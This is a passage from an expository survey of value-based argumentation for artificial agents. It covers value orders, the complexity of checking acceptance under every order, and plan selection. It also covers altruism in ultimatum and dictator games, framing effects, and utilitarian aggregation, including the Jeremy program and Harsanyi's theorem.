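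However, "objectively" overstates the result, which holds only for a given set of arguments and attacks. Dunne and Bench-Capon let B attack A, but not the reverse, because they judge that an actual threat to Hal overrides a potential threat to Carla. If A attacked B instead, the attack would always succeed, since both arguments concern life. The agent would then accept A and D under both orders, and Hal could never take the insulin. In Bench-Capon's own analysis of the case, which uses six arguments, the danger to Carla does defeat Hal's justification and makes it indefensible. If Carla is a pharmacist rather than a diabetic, that danger disappears, and Hal's justification survives when life ranks first. Two agents with identical values can therefore disagree about an "objective" conclusion because their designers chose different directions for one attack.

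### What to do with a failed attack

When life ranks first, the agent accepts both B and C, although C attacks B. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call C ineffective, meaning the agent has no argument that defeats C but will not act on it. Taking the insulin is justified but still violates Carla's property rights.

Bench-Capon's rule is only one way to treat an attack on a higher-ranked argument. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare it with reversing the attack, so that the attacked argument defeats its attacker, and with ignoring the preference, so that the attack succeeds after all. In the insulin case the three rules give different results:

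| Treatment of the attack | Accepted if life ranks first | Accepted if property ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | B, C | B, D |
| Reverse it | B | A, D |
| Let it succeed | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the reversal rule, B is no longer objectively acceptable. When property ranks first, B's attack on D fails and is reversed, so D defeats B, even though D is only the argument that Hal must replace what he takes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that reversal treats an outweighed argument as if it were refuted. The table supports their objection, at least in cases like this one, where Hal can both take the insulin and replace it.

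### Why each order gives one answer

Each order in the example led to exactly one preferred extension. Bench-Capon shows that this always happens if the order ranks every pair of values and every cycle of attacks contains at least two values.

This is because an attack succeeds only if the attacked argument's value ranks no higher than the attacker's, so rank can never rise along a chain of successful attacks. A chain that returned to its starting point would have to keep the same rank throughout, which would require a single value. Since no cycle has a single value, no cycle survives once the agent deletes the failed attacks.

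If the network of arguments has no cycles, the agent can settle every argument with two rules, which Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) state in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*. The agent accepts an argument once it has rejected every argument that defeats it, and rejects an argument once it has accepted one that defeats it. A finite network without cycles always contains an argument that nothing defeats, so the agent can start there and always accepts at least one argument. The result is unique because the rules never require the agent to make a choice.

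Dunne and Bench-Capon do not think the condition on cycles is very restrictive, because they regard a cycle with a single value as a sign of a badly formulated problem. But such a cycle arises whenever two rival actions promote the same value. In *Value-based Argumentation*, a government wants to reduce road deaths and can either install speed cameras or educate drivers. The arguments for the two options attack each other, and both promote life, so they form a cycle with a single value. Cameras intrude on privacy, which demotes freedom, and education strains the budget. If the government ranks budget above life and life above freedom, the cost objection defeats the argument for education, so the government installs cameras.

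If life ranks above both budget and freedom, neither objection succeeds and the two arguments for saving lives are tied. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would then choose education, because it avoids overriding the objection about freedom. But education means overriding the objection about cost, so this tie-break also requires freedom to rank above budget. The number of lives each policy would save does not affect the choice.

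### Checking every order

For an agent with one fixed order, Dunne and Bench-Capon note that the computation is fast: its time grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. A designer may want a stronger guarantee, such as that the agent will accept a safety argument whatever order its user chooses. With *k* values there are *k*! possible orders, so ten values give 3,628,800. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that a general shortcut is unlikely:

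| Question about an argument *x* | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does an agent with this order accept *x*? | Linear time |
| Does any order lead to accepting *x*? | NP-complete |
| Does every order lead to accepting *x*? | co-NP-complete |
| Does accepting *x* require ranking *v* above *v*′, and does some such order achieve it? | DP-complete |

Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. The proof for the second row translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an argumentation framework. The goal of the puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*".

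In the translation, each variable becomes a ring of four arguments with two alternating values, and ranking one value above the other represents making the variable true. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks the same target argument, and each ring attacks the clauses that its variable could make true. The agent accepts the target under at least one order of the values exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For the third row, Dunne and Bench-Capon add one argument that only the target attacks. The agent accepts this argument under every order exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

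Kim and colleagues disproved a conjecture of Dunne's by showing that the questions in the second and third rows remain hard even if at most two arguments share any value. The questions become easy if the arguments also divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group.

Dunne and Bench-Capon reply that real disputes involve few parties, so an agent can check each party's order separately. This works for a court case or a policy debate, but not for a guarantee that must cover users whose orders nobody knows. They also suggest that an agent could learn a person's order from the arguments that person accepts. If *x* attacks *y* and a person accepts both, that person must rank *y*'s value above *x*'s. Where the parties' orders are known and differ, *Disagree and Commit* (2025) offers more detail than a split between "every order" and "some order" by defining degrees of agreement between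 them.

An agent's priorities may also depend on circumstances. A safety argument might defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. Giving the agent a separate order of values for each context handles this case, but *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) shows that it cannot handle every case. Suppose three arguments attack one another in a cycle, and all three attacks succeed during an incident. Then the three arguments must share a value. Attacks between arguments that share a value always succeed, so no order can make one of these attacks fail during routine planning.

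Sadowski and Chudziak measured how often rankings of values could reproduce randomly generated patterns of defeat. With three arguments, this was possible in 54.9% of cases for one context and 10.5% for two. With five arguments and two contexts, it was possible in 0.003%. These percentages show how little of what a designer might specify can be expressed as a ranking of values, but they do not predict how often a designer will meet the problem, because real disputes are not random.

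### Arguing about whole plans

The examples so far concern one decision at a time. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, extend the approach to plans, and use modal logic to verify that a plan works before the agent argues about it. In their logic, □<sub>α</sub>φ means that φ holds after the agent performs action α. A sequence of actions is a plan for goal *p* in state *s* if

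$$s \models \Box_{\alpha_1}\Box_{\alpha_2}\cdots\Box_{\alpha_n}\, p.$$

The agent also checks which values the plan affects. A plan promotes or demotes a value if at least one of its steps does, so a plan can do both to the same value.

The agent turns each result of this check into an argument. If plan λ achieves the goal and promotes *v*, the agent constructs an ordinary argument ⟨+*v*, λ⟩ for following it. If λ achieves the goal but demotes *v*, the agent constructs a blocking argument ⟨−*v*, ¬λ⟩ against following it. Ordinary arguments for different plans attack each other, as do ordinary and blocking arguments about the same plan, but blocking arguments do not attack each other. The value order then determines which attacks succeed.

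In one example, a robot must get to a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety first, then its own good condition, then privacy.

| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the neighbour's garden | Nothing | Privacy |
| Take the normal path, then cross the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| Take the normal path, use the crosswalk, then step through water | Privacy and safety | Good condition |

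The safety argument for the crosswalk plan defeats the objection that the robot will get wet. Both this argument and the safety objection defeat the privacy argument for crossing elsewhere. No argument supports the garden plan. The only preferred extension supports the crosswalk plan, so the robot gets wet and buys the medicine.

Luo and colleagues prove that all the ordinary arguments in an extension support the same plan, so the agent never accepts arguments for two incompatible plans at once. They also say that their method selects a plan that promotes the top value and never one that demotes it, but it can select a plan that does both. If the robot's only plan promotes safety at one step and demotes it at another, the arguments for and against the plan defeat each other. This gives two preferred extensions. One of these extensions supports the plan, which makes it optimal by the paper's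 definition.

Because an ordinary argument needs a promoted value, no such argument supports a plan that achieves the goal without promoting or demoting any value. The agent therefore cannot choose that plan, even if every other plan does harm.

### Actions that promote several values

In Bench-Capon's definition, each argument has exactly one value, but many actions promote several. Luo and colleagues handle this simply, by writing a separate argument for each value. With this method, a plan's obvious advantage can fail to affect the result. Suppose two plans promote safety equally, but one also demotes privacy. The two safety arguments defeat each other, and the safety argument for the intrusive plan defeats the privacy objection. This leaves two preferred extensions, one for each plan, so both plans count as optimal even though only one invades privacy.

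An agent that makes a separate argument for each value also cannot add the values together. Speed cameras, for example, promote both life and compliance with the speed limit. If the government ranks freedom above each of these, the objection about freedom defeats both arguments for cameras, even if the government thinks that life and compliance together matter more than freedom.

Other researchers let an argument promote several values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, label one argument with both Carla's life and her freedom, and let it defeat an argument that promotes only her life. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, generalise this by letting the designer state preferences between values or directly between arguments. An algorithm then derives the most likely order over all the arguments. The designer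 could specify, for example, that the case for cameras outranks the objection about freedom. The drawback is a larger number of possible judgements, since ten values can form 1,023 combinations.

### How strongly an action promotes a value

A value order also ignores degree. If life ranks above property, an argument based on a tiny risk to someone's life withstands an argument based on the destruction of a street of empty houses. Atkinson and colleagues assign each goal a number between −1 and 1 for the degree to which it promotes a value. But the tests that generate attacks depend only on whether this number is positive, negative or zero, and the value order does not use it. A goal that promotes life to degree 0.01 therefore counts as much as one that promotes it to degree 1.

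One reply is to divide a quantity into bands and treat each band as a separate fact. *Value-based Argumentation* does this for the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. The model distinguishes offers of more than half, exactly half, less than half and nothing, and sets a threshold below which the second player finds an offer insulting. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that value orders for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life gave offers and refusals very close to those observed in 15 small-scale societies. They built these orders after the experiments, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but it suggests that a few well-chosen bands can sometimes replace exact amounts.

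Another reply is to build degrees of strength into the framework. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) gives each agent its own scores and thresholds, much like those of Wyner and colleagues, which determine that agent's argumentation framework. The group accepts only the arguments that every agent accepts. Strength can then affect the outcome, but a single dissenter can too, however little that agent has at stake. A utilitarian agent would instead weigh the dissenter's loss against everyone else's gain.

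Ranking values does little to help a purely utilitarian agent decide between arguments. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) treats utilitarian and Kantian ethics as two values in a dispute over whether to give a beggar food or money. Ranking the utilitarian value first favours food, and the reverse order favours money. But a purely utilitarian agent has only one value, total welfare. All its arguments therefore promote the same value, so every attack succeeds and Bench-Capon's framework reduces to Dung's.

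If such an agent can save either one person or five, the arguments for the two rescues attack each other and neither wins. The designer can break the tie by letting only the argument for saving five attack the other, much as Dunne and Bench-Capon let Hal's actual danger override Carla's potential one. The agent makes the right choice, but only because someone compared the two outcomes beforehand.

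## Altruism as a ranking of values

If an agent treats its own money and another person's money as separate values, it can be selfish or altruistic depending on which it ranks higher. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney develop this idea in *Altruism and Agents* (2009), using bargaining games from experimental economics. In these games, people often give away money they could keep, so researchers can compare the choices of value-based agents with this behaviour.

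### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game from the previous section, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Two players who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer.

The model uses six values: each player's money, each player's contentment, equality and generosity. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2017) sorts offers into four bands and sets the threshold for a fair offer at 35%. The table shows how accepting an offer affects equality and the responder's own two values. Refusing leaves all three unchanged.

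| Offer | Accepting promotes | Accepting demotes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Responder's money and contentment | Equality |
| Exactly 50% | Responder's money and contentment | Nothing |
| 35% to 50% | Responder's money | Equality |
| Less than 35% | Responder's money | Responder's contentment, equality |

Suppose the responder cares little about equality and receives an insulting offer of 10%. The argument for accepting is that accepting promotes the responder's money, and the objection is that accepting demotes its contentment. If the responder ranks money above contentment, the objection fails and the responder accepts, but if it ranks contentment higher, the objection defeats the argument and the responder refuses. A responder that ranks equality above both would refuse any offer other than exactly half, even 60%.

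A proposer that ranks the other player's money first offers more than half. Any smaller offer is open to the objection that a larger one would give the other player more money. The case against the larger offer rests on equality or the proposer's own money, which both rank lower, so it fails. The top band of offers runs from just over half to the whole sum. If the designer divided this band more finely, the same reasoning would lead the agent to offer everything.

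Here are the results when the players divide 100 units, with the proposer's share first:

| Proposer | Responder ranks money first | Responder ranks contentment first |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks its own money first and offers 10 | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ranks the other's money first and offers 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |

If money measured welfare, a utilitarian agent would care only about avoiding a refusal, because every accepted offer produces the same total of 100. As responder it would accept an offer of 10, and as proposer it would make whichever offer the other player was most likely to accept. An altruistic proposer may offer more than is needed to avoid a refusal.

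Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney propose selfish, altruistic and responsive value orders for different kinds of agent system. The 2009 paper did not test this proposal, but the games show why the choice matters. An agent that bargains for its owner against strangers must put some value on its own money, or its owner will lose most of every deal. Agents that all work for one owner can rank each other's money first, since the owner gains the same amount either way. An agent that meets both generous and greedy partners has reason to respond to their behavior. Even a fixed order can produce some responsiveness, because a responder that puts contentment first cooperates with fair proposers and punishes stingy ones.

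### How people play

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money, and the other has to take whatever the dictator gives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008), in *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, report that about 70% of dictators typically give something and that dictators transfer around a quarter of the money. In one experiment by Forsythe and colleagues with $10 to divide, 79% gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

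Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 ultimatum game results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders' behaviour, but not proposers', differed between regions of the world.

Henrich and colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies and found much wider variation. The Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews, offered 58% on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, who cooperate little outside the family, more than three-quarters of offers were below 30%, and responders refused only one. The Tsimane accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were at or below 30%. Hadza responders in Tanzania refused 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused some offers below half and some above it. Henrich and colleagues linked differences between societies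 to how much people cooperate at work and how often they trade in markets.

Value orders can fit these results, which pure self-interest cannot explain. But it is unclear how much of the fit comes from the model and how much from the freedom to choose an order after seeing the data.

### Explaining behaviour or fitting it

In the 2008 model of the dictator game, the dictator can keep 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100 out of 100. The model uses five values: the dictator's money, the other player's money, giving, equality and image. Keeping everything demotes image because it makes the dictator look mean. The dictator wants as much money as possible, but any gift satisfies the value of giving.

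Suppose an agent compares the options on its top value, then uses the next value to break ties, and so on. There are 120 ways to rank five values, and they lead to these choices:

| Dictator keeps | Order required | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Own money first | 24 |
| 70 | Own money above equality and the other's money, but below giving or image | 16 |
| 50 | Equality above both players' money | 40 |
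| 30 | None | 0 |
| 0 | The other's money above own money and equality | 40 |

The order can therefore produce all of the five choices except keeping 30. To prefer keeping 30 to giving everything away, the dictator must rank its own money above the other's, but then it would rather keep 70.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that people rank their own money above the other player's. This leaves only three options, keeping 50, 70 or 100, and almost all subjects choose one of them. The model explains why someone who wants to give, but cares more about money than equality, makes a small gift. It doesn't predict how many people will have these preferences. To account for the 20% who give half, a researcher has to infer from their choice that they rank equality highly.

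The match with the common $3 gift also depends on the options offered. An agent that is content with any gift chooses the smallest available, here 30. If the designer added an option to keep 99, the same agent would give 1.

Different rankings of values can also lead to the same behaviour. A concern for equality could explain why some Au and Gnau responders refused offers above half. But Henrich and colleagues report that accepting a large gift in these societies creates an obligation that the giver can call in later, so the same refusals may reflect anxiety about debt. A designer cannot tell from the refusals alone which value to give the agent.

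*Modeling Human Decision Making with Defeasible Logic Programming* (2020) presents another argumentation model of the dictator game. The model reproduces answers that people gave in a survey, which shows that arguments can represent the reported choices. A stronger test would be to infer people's rankings of values from one set of choices and use those rankings to predict another set.

### Putting a weight on the other player's payoff

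The main alternative is a utility function like the one in the earlier gift example, which adds the agent's own payoff to *w* times the other's. This simple version does badly in the dictator game. The dictator keeps everything if *w* is below 1, gives everything away if *w* is above 1, and is indifferent between all splits if *w* is 1.

The model can produce intermediate gifts if each additional dollar is worth less than the one before. Suppose the dictator keeps *x* out of 100 and maximises

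$$\ln x + w\ln(100-x).$$

The dictator's best choice is to keep *x* = 100/(1 + *w*). A dictator with *w* = 1 keeps 50, one with *w* = 3/7 keeps 70, and one with *w* = 1/4 keeps 80. A single number can therefore represent many degrees of altruism, while a ranking can only put the other person's money above or below the dictator's own.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, represent self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt as continuous parameters. Their participants watched other people choose between two divisions of money and then predicted what those people would choose next. The researchers model this learning as Bayesian updating, in which each observed choice changes how probable the different parameter values are. An agent could use the same method to learn how much a person cares about others, without placing that person in one of a few categories.

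*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) compares agents with human data from five ultimatum game studies, covering 5,950 demands and replies. Its value-based agents assign weights to wealth and fairness, so the comparison does not test the three orders from 2009. The table compares people's first-round behaviour with that of three kinds of agent. A demand is how much of 1,000 the proposer wants to keep.

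| Players | Average demand | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Agents that weigh wealth against fairness | 561 | 82% |
| Self-interested agents that learn from past rewards | 551 | 60% |
| Agents that do what they think others expect | 494 | 50% |

Mercuur and colleagues searched for the mean and spread of the value-based agents' weights that best reproduced the average demand and the acceptance rate, then judged the model by the same two averages. This makes the close match weaker evidence for the model. On average, the resulting agents gave fairness more weight than wealth, about 1.28 against 0.73.

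Mercuur and colleagues combined the two values with a function that penalises an outcome more steeply as satisfaction with either value approaches zero, which allows demands between half and everything. In a weighted sum, each unit the proposer demands above 500 would add 1/1,000 to its satisfaction with wealth and take 1/500 from its satisfaction with fairness. The proposer would therefore demand everything if wealth had more than twice the weight of fairness, and half if it had less.

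The value-based agents also cannot learn. Their weights stay fixed, so their behaviour never changes, whereas people's demands rose slightly over ten rounds and their acceptance rate fell and then recovered. Adding some agents that follow perceived norms brought the results closer to human behaviour, but no mixture fully reproduced it.

### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because of how someone presents a choice, even though the possible outcomes are the same. Bardsley found that dictators in the dictator game became less generous when they could take the other player's money. In the meta-analysis *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) reported no statistically significant effect of a taking option. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-examined that analysis and found that the option significantly reduced giving.

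Atkinson and Bench-Capon show how such an effect can arise in their 2008 model. They keep the same five final divisions but change who holds the money at the start. A choice promotes the value of giving only if it increases the other player's money. If the other player already has all 100 units, no choice can do this, but taking some of the money can promote equality.

The table compares two agents that both rank their own money second. The first ranks giving highest, and any gift satisfies that value. The second ranks equality highest, and any move towards a more equal division satisfies it. When both players start with nothing, only an equal split counts in the model as promoting equality.

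| Money at the start (dictator, other) | Giving first | Equality first |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Dictator ends with 70 | Dictator ends with 50 |
| 100, 0 | Dictator ends with 70 | Dictator ends with 70 |
| 0, 100 | Dictator ends with 100 | Dictator ends with 70 |

The agent that ranks giving first hands over 30 when it starts with the money, but takes all 100 when the other player starts with it, even though its value order is the same in both cases. A utility function that depends only on the final division cannot produce this reversal, because it gives each division the same score no matter who started with the money.

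But a utility function can take the starting point into account. Suppose an agent's utility is its final amount of money, plus 40 if its choice increases the other player's money. If the agent starts with 100, giving away 30 yields a utility of 70 + 40 = 110, compared with 100 for keeping everything. If the other player starts with 100, the agent cannot get the bonus, so it takes everything. This utility function produces the first agent's choices in all three cases. A bonus of 60 for promoting equality instead produces the second agent's choices.

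Argumentation is therefore not the only way to explain framing effects. Atkinson and Bench-Capon themselves allow that a utility function could work if it applied to the steps between states. They say that arguments give a clearer explanation, and that people find it hard to attach numbers to their interests. Someone may find it easier to work out their preferences by considering what each ranking of values would lead them to do. These are reasons to use arguments when explaining a choice or asking people about their values, but they don't show that arguments predict behaviour better.

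Atkinson and Bench-Capon also suggest that framing may change the ranking of values itself. For example, seeing the other player start with all the money might make equality seem more important. That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test, because a researcher can account for almost any framing effect by choosing a new ranking for each presentation.

### What a strict order cannot express

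In a strict order, the smallest gain in the top value outweighs any loss in the values below it. Consider an agent with two choices to make:

| Choice | Option | Agent's money | Other's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 1,000 | 10 |
| First choice | B | 0 | 11 |
| Second choice | C | 11 | 0 |
| Second choice | D | 10 | 1,000 |

An agent that ranks the other player's money first picks B, giving up 1,000 so that the other can have 1 more. An agent that ranks its own money first picks C, denying the other player 1,000 to gain 1 for itself. Neither ranking leads an agent to pick both A and D, which most people would probably consider the sensible choices. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum picks both for any *w* between 0.001 and 1,000. A utilitarian agent has *w* = 1, well inside this range.

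The designer could add "total money" as another value and rank it first. The agent would then choose A and D, but only because the designer had summed the payoffs before applying the ranking.

Dividing amounts into bands helps in some cases but creates sharp boundaries. With a threshold of 35%, a responder that ranks contentment above money will refuse $340,000 out of a million dollars but accept $350,000. It applies the same threshold when the players divide $10, because the ranking does not depend on how much money a refusal would cost.

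Atkinson and Bench-Capon count the absence of trade-offs as an advantage. They argue that in extreme situations, some risks are too great to run for a small benefit. But weights can also rule out trade-offs. Suppose two values are measured in whole dollars from 0 to 100. If the first has a weight of 101 and the second a weight of 1, a gain of $1 in the first always outweighs the largest possible loss in the second. The designer can use a large weight where trade-offs would be dangerous and smaller weights elsewhere, whereas a strict order rules out trade-offs even when the situation is not extreme.

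### Bringing expected utility into the arguments

Proposers also don't know how the responder will react, and the earlier models deal with this by making assumptions about the responder's values. In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016), Atkinson and Bench-Capon try to avoid such assumptions by giving each value a weight and calculating the expected utility of each action. Their 2017 article develops the method further and lets value labels depend on the action taken as well as on the states before and after it. If Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not, for instance, catching the same fish promotes pleasure only when Tom does it.

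For each possible joint action, the agent multiplies the degree to which the joint action promotes or demotes each value by that value's weight, and adds the results. This gives the utility *u* of the joint action. The expected utility of the agent's own action α is then

$$EU(\alpha) = p\,u(j_0) + (1-p)\,u(j_w),$$

where *j*<sub>0</sub> is the joint action the agent hopes for, *p* is its probability, and *j*<sub>w</sub> is the worst joint action that could happen instead.

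Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they receive 3 each, and if both defect, they receive 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure each payoff as a gain or loss relative to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. The last three columns show the agent's utility under different weights.

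| Agent, other | Payoffs | Own money only | Other's money also counts, at 0.5 | Guilt also counts, at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0, 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects, cooperates | 5, 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects, defects | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that values only its own money should defect whatever the other player does. If it also gives the other player's money a weight of 0.5, its expected utility is 1 + 2*p* for cooperating and 3.5*p* for defecting, where *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates. The agent should then cooperate if *p* is below 2/3 and defect if it is above. If the agent also feels guilt for exploiting a cooperator, cooperation is better at every probability.

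The same payoffs determine how altruistic an agent without guilt must be to cooperate. If the other player defects, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so the agent cooperates when *w* exceeds 1/4. If the other player cooperates, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so *w* must exceed 2/3. An agent with *w* between these thresholds therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Henrich and colleagues observed the opposite in their subjects, who rewarded cooperation and punished defection. To produce this reciprocity, the designer needs another value, such as guilt or fairness.

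Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these calculations into three kinds of argument. An adviser can recommend an action because it has the highest expected utility at every probability, because its expected utility is never negative, or because it is best within some range of probabilities. An opponent can object that the argument includes an irrelevant value, omits a relevant one, or weights one too heavily or too lightly. The adviser can then say how far a weight can change before the recommendation fails. For example, cooperation is still best at every probability if the other's money has a weight of 0.7, but not if the weight falls to 0.5.

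This partly combines the strengths of the two approaches, because the agent can make trade-offs while its reasons remain open to challenge. But when neither action is best at every probability, the agent still has to judge how likely the other player is to cooperate.

The formula can also be too pessimistic when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of yielding 10, a 9% chance of yielding 9 and a 1% chance of yielding −100. Its expected utility is 8.81. The formula assigns the remaining 10% to the worst outcome and gives −1, so the agent would prefer a certain gain of 1.

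### From two players to many

Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma public goods games, though the term usually refers to games in which several people can contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone. Suppose four players can each put money into a pot, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally. Each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.5 and the other three gain 1.5 in total. A selfish player contributes nothing, but a player contributes everything if it gives each other player's payoff more than 1/3 of the weight it gives its own.

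The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of players, since *n* agents with *m* actions each have *m<sup>n</sup>* combinations. Atkinson and Bench-Capon group together combinations that lead to the same result for a given action by the agent. For example, suppose three responders vote on an offer and each has an independent 1/6 chance of refusing. The proposer only needs to consider whether enough of them accept, not which ones. The chance of acceptance is about 93% if a majority is enough and 58% if they must all agree.

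### Testing the weighted model

The 2016 paper compares three sets of weights with the ultimatum game results from small-scale societies, and the 2017 article extends the comparison to seven societies. In the table, "fair" means 35% to 50%, "low" means less than 35%, and *p* is the probability that the responder accepts.

| Society | Proposer's weights | Predicted offer | Most common offer |
|---|---|---|---|
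| Lamelara | Generosity 1, own money 0.3 | Half | 50% |
| Orma | Other's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | Half | 50% |
| Machiguenga | Own money 0.3 | Low | Below 25% |
| Ache | Own money 1, generosity 1, other's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | Half | 50% |
| Hadza | Own money 1, other's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | Half if *p* is below 0.4, otherwise low | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
| Gnau and Au | Own contentment 1, own money 0.5 | Fair if *p* is below 0.4, otherwise low | Gnau 40%, Au 30% |

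The Hadza provide the most informative comparison because the same set of weights has to explain the results from two camps. Responders accepted 20% of low offers in the large camp and 69% in the small one. These rates fall on either side of the predicted switching point of 40%, and the most common offers differ between the camps in the direction the model predicts.

The Gnau fit less well. They accepted only 60% of offers, and the model predicts a low offer at that rate. Their most common offer was 40%, which counts as fair. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat this as a match because the Gnau refuse offers so often. That would be right only if Gnau responders accepted low offers much less often than offers in general.

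How well the model fits the data also depends on the statistic used. The model predicts that the Lamelara will offer exactly half, which matches their most common offer but not their average of 58%.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after the experiments, using their own opinions about what each society values. With six weights for each of six profiles, they had 36 numbers to choose and only eight common offers to match. They call the results encouraging and propose a better test, in which researchers would first measure people's values, perhaps with a questionnaire, and then check whether those values predict how the same people play.

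## Adding up welfare across people

An agent that affects many people needs a way to combine their gains and losses into one judgement. A utilitarian agent adds them up. The result depends on how the designer scales each person's welfare, and some philosophers think an agent should not add welfare across people at all.

### Jeremy, a program that adds pleasure

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe one of the simplest utilitarian programs. They first presented it in 2005 and called it Jeremy, the first name of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user enters the possible actions and the people each one would affect. For every person and action, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and whether it is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2).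 The program computes

$$\text{total}(a) = \sum_i \text{pleasure}_i(a) \times \text{likelihood}_i(a)$$

and recommends the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it presents them all as equally right.

Suppose an assistant can book one of two outings for three people. Outing A is very likely to be very pleasurable for two of them, and not very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the third. Outing B is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for all three. A scores 1.6 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 3.4 and B scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so Jeremy recommends A. A fuller version of the formula also multiplies each term by the duration of the pleasure. If B lasted two days and A one, B would score 4.8 and Jeremy would recommend B instead.

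The coarse categories distort some choices. Agony counts as only twice as bad as slight displeasure, so Jeremy would let one person suffer agony (−1.6) to spare three people slight displeasure (−2.4). Jeremy also treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a one-in-five risk, because 0.2 is the lowest likelihood available. Finer estimates would solve both problems.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a program can follow this theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it does the arithmetic strictly and is impartial. They abandoned the theory anyway, because most ethicists think it permits violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five. Their next program, MedEthEx, deals with patients who refuse treatment, and balances several duties, including avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. It learned a principle from four training cases that covered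 the other 14 possible cases.

Finer estimates would not answer the objection about rights, which concerns addition itself. Suppose the assistant knows exactly how much welfare each person would get:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Worst-off person | Largest loss from choosing this option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 5 |
| Option B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 4 |

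An agent that maximises total welfare chooses A, while one that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person chooses B. An agent that responds to the strongest single complaint also chooses B, because choosing A leaves the third person 5 worse off, while choosing B leaves each of the others only 4 worse off. A designer who wants the agent to maximise the total needs a reason for adding welfare across people.

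### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered such a reason in 1955. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and three assumptions:

- The overall ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that someone can assign a number to each outcome so that a lottery ranks higher exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher.
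- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

The numbers in the first two assumptions are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the founders of the theory. Harsanyi proved that the overall utility *u* must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, which Mongin (1994) writes as

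$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

The proof first uses the Pareto condition to show that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give every person the same expected utility, so overall value depends only on individual expected utilities. It then uses the fact that the expected utility of a mixture of lotteries is the average of their expected utilities, weighted by probability. For example, a coin toss between A and B gives the three people 8, 8 and 3.5, and its overall value must be halfway between the values of A and B. Because this averaging holds for every mixture, each extra unit of a person's utility always adds the same amount to overall value. That amount is the person's weight *a<sub>i</sub>*. The Pareto condition allows every weight to be positive.

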